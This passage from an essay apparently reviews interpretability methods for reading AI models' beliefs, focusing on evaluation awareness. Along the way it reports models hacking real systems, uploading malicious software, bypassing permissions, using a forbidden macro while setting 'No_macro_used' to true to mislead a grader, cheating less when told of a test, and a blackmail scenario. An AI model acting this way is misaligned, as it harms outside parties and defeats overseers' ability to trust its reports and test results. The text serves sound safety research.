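Factuality supervision could even make an explainer less useful for studying reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing told their judge that claims about the model's inner state "earn nothing and cost nothing", but also told it to reserve the lowest score for explanations that were "mostly invented, wrong, or uncheckable". A verbalizer could raise its reward by replacing a correct account of the target's thoughts with facts about the text. Such training might also have removed the early references to Russian, because the sampled continuations might all have been in English.

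Bauer and colleagues' questions come closer to reasoning, because the oracle has to predict what Qwen will write next in Qwen's reasoning. Such training rewards an oracle for predicting Qwen's stated reasons, which may differ from the causes of its answer. RECAP has a similar limit. It can confirm that the target stores a fact, but Dingeto found that altering activations at the relevant layer barely changed the target's behaviour. Training on measured interventions addresses causes, but one of those models learned to cite the user's opinion as a cause whether or not it had an effect.

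No study has compared these remedies on the same target. A fair comparison would need to measure how specific the claims are as well as how many are false. Researchers could also combine some of the remedies. Flow-NLA changes the reconstruction reward and factuality supervision adds a second reward to it, so one autoencoder could be trained with both. Researchers could then test whether its remaining claims about causes predict what happens when someone edits the prompt.

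## What can an explanation establish when the truth cannot be checked?

An auditor can test a claim about causes by editing the prompt and rerunning the target model. But auditors often want to know what a model believed or intended at a particular moment, and a rerun doesn't show that directly. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports on UK government tests in which AI models took 19 actions to try to hack outside parties, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The testers could count the actions, but they were unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action" and to what extent it believed the scenario was fictional.

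The answer affects what developers should do next. Clearer signs that a system is real might stop an agent that attacks only systems it takes to be simulated, but they would not stop an agent that attacks either way.

When an explainer reports that another network holds a belief, researchers have no record of the network's beliefs to compare the report with. They can only work out what else should be true if the report is right, and check that.

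### Does the model suspect a test?

The most thorough attempt concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only because it suspects a test may behave worse in ordinary use. Developers usually measure this awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for statements that it suspects a test, but a model can have that suspicion without writing it down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AI Security Institute figures on two versions of Claude. When the institute asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

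Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their NLA to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. From each transcript they picked 50 random tokens in the model's replies and ran the verbalizer on the activation at each one. A grader model then checked the explanations for references to a test, and a transcript counted as aware if at least one of its 50 explanations contained one. The grader was supposed to ignore explanations that merely described the type of task. It agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations they graded by hand.

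In a test of whether Opus would take destructive actions while coding, this method flagged 16% of transcripts, although Opus never openly mentioned a test. Anthropic's announcement also reports 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and less than 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai.

These percentages depend heavily on the choice of 50 tokens. Suppose every explanation has the same independent chance q of mentioning a test. The share of transcripts flagged is then

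1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

A result of 26% corresponds to a q of only about 0.6%. With the same q, sampling 10 tokens would flag 6% of transcripts and sampling 100 would flag 45%. These figures assume that explanations are independent, which real ones aren't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also call the rule arbitrary, and they warn that a score of 20% doesn't mean Opus believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They use the scores only to compare conditions.

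#### Three ways to change the suspicion

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe the belief, so they changed conditions that should make it stronger or weaker and checked whether the score moved in the same direction.

They began by comparing tests with real use. The score exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Opus never openly mentioned a test. For a baseline, they applied the method to 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and it flagged two (4%). With so few transcripts, the true baseline rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a score just over 5% is little evidence of a difference from real use. The 26% score on SWE-bench is more convincing because it is above that range.

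Next they steered the model. They computed the difference between activations from a prompt stating that the model was being tested and activations from a matched prompt, then added or subtracted this difference at every layer. On all six evaluations they sampled, adding it raised the score and subtracting it lowered the score. The verbalizer reads one of the altered layers, which weakens this evidence, because its explanations may have mentioned testing simply because the researchers had inserted the idea there. Transcripts from an earlier audit help a little. On three evaluations where Opus sometimes voiced suspicion openly, subtracting the difference also reduced those statements, so the change did affect the model itself.

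Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to seem more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice question about an unknown compound became a message from a chemist who had "just synthesized" it and wanted help identifying it. The score stayed the same or fell on all 11, though several of the drops were within the noise, and some scores had started too low to fall much.

#### The blackmail test

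The exception was the scenario in which Opus could blackmail an engineer. It was the only evaluation where Opus openly voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and there the NLA's score was lower than the rate of open statements.

Sampling explains part of this. If a statement of suspicion took up 20 tokens of a 3,000-token reply, a random sample of 50 tokens would include one of them less than 30% of the time. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked at tokens right beside the open statements, and the explanations for those tokens didn't mention a test either. The model's own words are the closest thing this study has to a record of its suspicion, and the NLA often missed the suspicion they stated. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model suspected nothing.

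### Belief or benchmark format?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect unspoken evaluation awareness, because the score moved as predicted under all three changes. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but object that nothing shows this state to be a belief. A state that tracked how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would respond to the three changes in the same way.

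The objection fits the realism edits especially well, because they were meant to make a prompt less artificial. Some of the explanations that the grader counted as aware also support it. One was "Consistent with swebench task format", and another described "a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a well-known set of science questions). Someone helping a friend revise can recognise an exam question without believing they are sitting the exam. Both flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so testing was already the subject.

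To separate the effects of belief and format, researchers can keep the question the same and change only what they tell the model about it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* does this with a version of Qwen3.5-27B that marks its answers when it recognizes an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues trained it on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it not to discuss evaluations or the symbol in its reasoning.

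When the prompt identified the model as one of that family, the model added the symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5.0% of harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. Telling it that the interaction was an evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%. Telling it that the interaction was not an evaluation reduced both figures to 0.1% or less. The questions hadn't changed, so their format alone can't have determined whether the model added the symbol.

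The researchers then tested whether tools that read activations could predict the symbol before it appeared, and none did so reliably. The best of 18 ways of questioning an activation oracle had a median AUC of 0.63 across four benchmarks, where 0.5 is guessing. A copy of Qwen with no oracle training got 0.58 with its own best of the 18. The best probe reached 0.66, and a method that translates activations into likely words reached 0.72.

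They regard this as an easy case because the model relied on obvious cues. It is also partly artificial, because the model learned the rule of adding a symbol from documents. A tool could detect that the model recognises a test yet fail to predict whether it would follow that rule. They didn't test an NLA. Running one on the same model, with each question labelled first as an evaluation and then as something else, would directly test Šekrst and Geld's objection.

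### When something else can confirm the suggestion

Other suggestions from the same NLA led to facts that researchers could check, and the replies in Russian are the clearest example. In the conversation that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, the explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message, and Opus still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Both results suggest that the word did not cause the switch to Russian.

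The references were so persistent, and began so long before any plausible cue, that the researchers guessed the training data contained mismatched prompts and replies. They then searched the data and found some. Because the search could have found none, the result supports their hypothesis about the data.

This evidence is weaker support for the explanations' implication that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. Training on mismatched pairs might simply have taught Opus to reply in another language to English that sounded slightly foreign. The researchers also may not have needed the NLA, given the later finding that Opus 4.8 could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour.

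In the other case, Opus had to use a calculation tool for a simple sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately. The NLA's explanations suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result.

To check this, the researchers used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature found by a sparse autoencoder contributed to a particular output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Opus was still reading the problem. When it wrote its answer, it drew on both its earlier result and the tool's, but more on its own.

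Šekrst and Geld regard a graph as a hypothesis until someone intervenes on the model. In the example about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for Texas with one for California, and the model answered Sacramento. A comparable test here would be to suppress the features for 91 and check whether Opus reports 492.

An auditor would probably care more about whether Opus meant to deceive the user. The explanations mentioned deception only at the token where Opus gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that Opus registered the discrepancy and had not planned to hide it. That may be right, but the attribution graph supports only the account of where 491 came from. The conclusion about intent relies on earlier explanations not mentioning deception, and explanations often leave out things the target represents.

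### Explainers in published assessments

Developers report such findings in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. According to a summary in *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a verbalizer that "may confabulate", but treats consistent mentions of a concept across positions as solid evidence. That goes well beyond the published evidence on repetition, which shows only that claims about the input text are more likely to be true when repeated.

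In one task described in that card, Mythos Preview had to avoid using macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. Explanations of its activations described this as a trick to mislead a grader. Anthropic reported in its announcement that NLAs "revealed" that Claude was thinking about how to avoid detection.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed this up with the experiment in which a prompt rewarded even numbers. The result shows that an NLA can pick up information about rewards, but because the experiment used a toy task and a different model, it doesn't confirm what Mythos Preview intended.

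A person who read only the transcript would see a macro and a statement that there was none, and might well conclude that the model was trying to mislead someone. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, point out that most case studies in system cards don't compare the explanations with what a reader could infer from the transcript alone. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much the explainer added. They suggest separating what is visible in the transcript from what only the tools revealed. For the macro, the explanations would contribute the idea of a grader, which the model's output did not mention.

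#### What "the model believed" implies

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues also examine claims about belief, such as one from a recent card that "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". They argue that this claim reassures readers only because it implies that the model would not have bypassed the permissions if it had thought this was wrong. Their tests with edited prompts had found that explainers did not help predict what would have happened under different conditions.

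They add that researchers often read the activations after the model has acted. A representation of deception at that point may be very different from an intention to deceive. This is also a problem for the rigged calculator case.

It can be hard to design an edit that changes only the belief in question, but two incidents in a later assessment by Anthropic show how much such experiments can reveal. During cybersecurity exercises, Claude models were told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake left them connected, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic first reported that Claude appeared to have attacked these systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation, which had relied on the models' written reasoning, and wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

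In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly stated that the environment was simulated. Researchers restarted it from points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

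Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was permitted. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead far less often. Its stated assumption about permission therefore seems to have affected its behaviour much more than Mythos 5's stated belief in a simulation affected Mythos 5's behaviour.

Anthropic also analysed the models' activations, but gave little weight to the results, which "weakly suggested" that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its confidence. The experiments with edited transcripts provided stronger evidence. They show that a modest change in the evidence wouldn't have stopped Mythos 5, but they don't establish what it believed, because it could have half-believed in the simulation or ignored the question.

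#### Forty-three per cent

According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the more recent card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. For each transcript, an investigator uses interpretability tools to read the model's internal states, and a judge then assigns the score. A score of 6 means that the readings connect the awareness to something the model chose or did.

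This measure is more ambitious than the one based on 50 tokens, because it requires the model's awareness to "shape a substantive choice". The judge bases this causal claim on readings of activations. The 43% may be useful for comparing models, but it doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 would have acted differently in 43% of the transcripts if it had believed they were real. cheema complains that the card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

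Such an estimate can be made without reading a belief. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a quick test by adding one line to a task that tempts models to cheat. The line said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single task, and the added line was much blunter than the cues in most tests. The result shows how Fable 5.2 behaves when told about a test, but not how often it suspects one unprompted.

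### Hypotheses or testimony

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues defend explainers mainly as a source of hypotheses. At the start of an audit, researchers often have only a vague idea of why a model did something odd, and a verbalizer can raise a possibility that they wouldn't have thought to ask about. If checking a lead takes little effort, even a tool that is often wrong can be worth using. The faulty translations were a lead of this kind.

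They also see advantages over asking the target whether it had been in a test. When it answers, the target can reread the whole transcript and draw a conclusion it hadn't reached at the time. A verbalizer receives one activation, so it has less to draw new conclusions from. The target might also answer dishonestly. The assessment of Mythos 5 provides some evidence for this worry, since the model was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

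Šekrst and Geld accept using explanations as leads, but they object that the advice to verify them works best where it is least needed. Researchers can search training data for bad translations, but if they suspect hidden aims or deception in a released model, they may have nothing to search. The hypothesis then remains unverified, and people may start to treat it as a finding.

They describe this as a slide from explanation to testimony. We usually believe people who say that coriander tastes of soap to them, because people have a good record of reporting how things taste to them. A verbalizer has no such record of reporting the purposes of internal states. Anthropic's announcement nevertheless describes the method as turning "Claude's thoughts into text", and Šekrst and Geld cite press reports describing it as revealing what models actually think. The announcement does include warnings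 about errors, but others can easily leave them out when they repeat the story.

They propose three conditions for using an explanation as evidence:

- **Independence:** researchers test a sample of the claims about what a state does by altering the target, a check to which the verbalizer's training could not have adapted.
- **Reference:** the words that identify a state appear in a separate field from claims about its purpose, with untested claims marked as hypotheses.
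- **Stakes:** the standard of proof rises with the cost of a mistake, and the explainer's measured rate of false claims about the input serves as a minimum estimate of its error rate on claims that nobody can check.

The evidence supports the first two well. The minimum estimate is harder to justify, because nobody knows whether claims about reasoning are false more often or less often than claims about the input.

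Šekrst and Geld may also be too pessimistic about hidden beliefs. The experiments on Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 tested what a stated belief implied about behaviour, without a direct record of the belief. Researchers could test an explainer's claims the same way if they can rerun the model from the right point. Outside auditors often can't, and some claims imply nothing definite enough to test.

For example, in the blackmail scenario, the explanation that the scenario felt constructed may identify a state that responds to contrived situations. It is a separate claim that Opus declined to blackmail the engineer because it suspected the scenario was contrived. Researchers could test that claim by making the scenario more realistic, as they did with other prompts, but counting how often Opus resorts to blackmail instead of how often the explanations mention a test.
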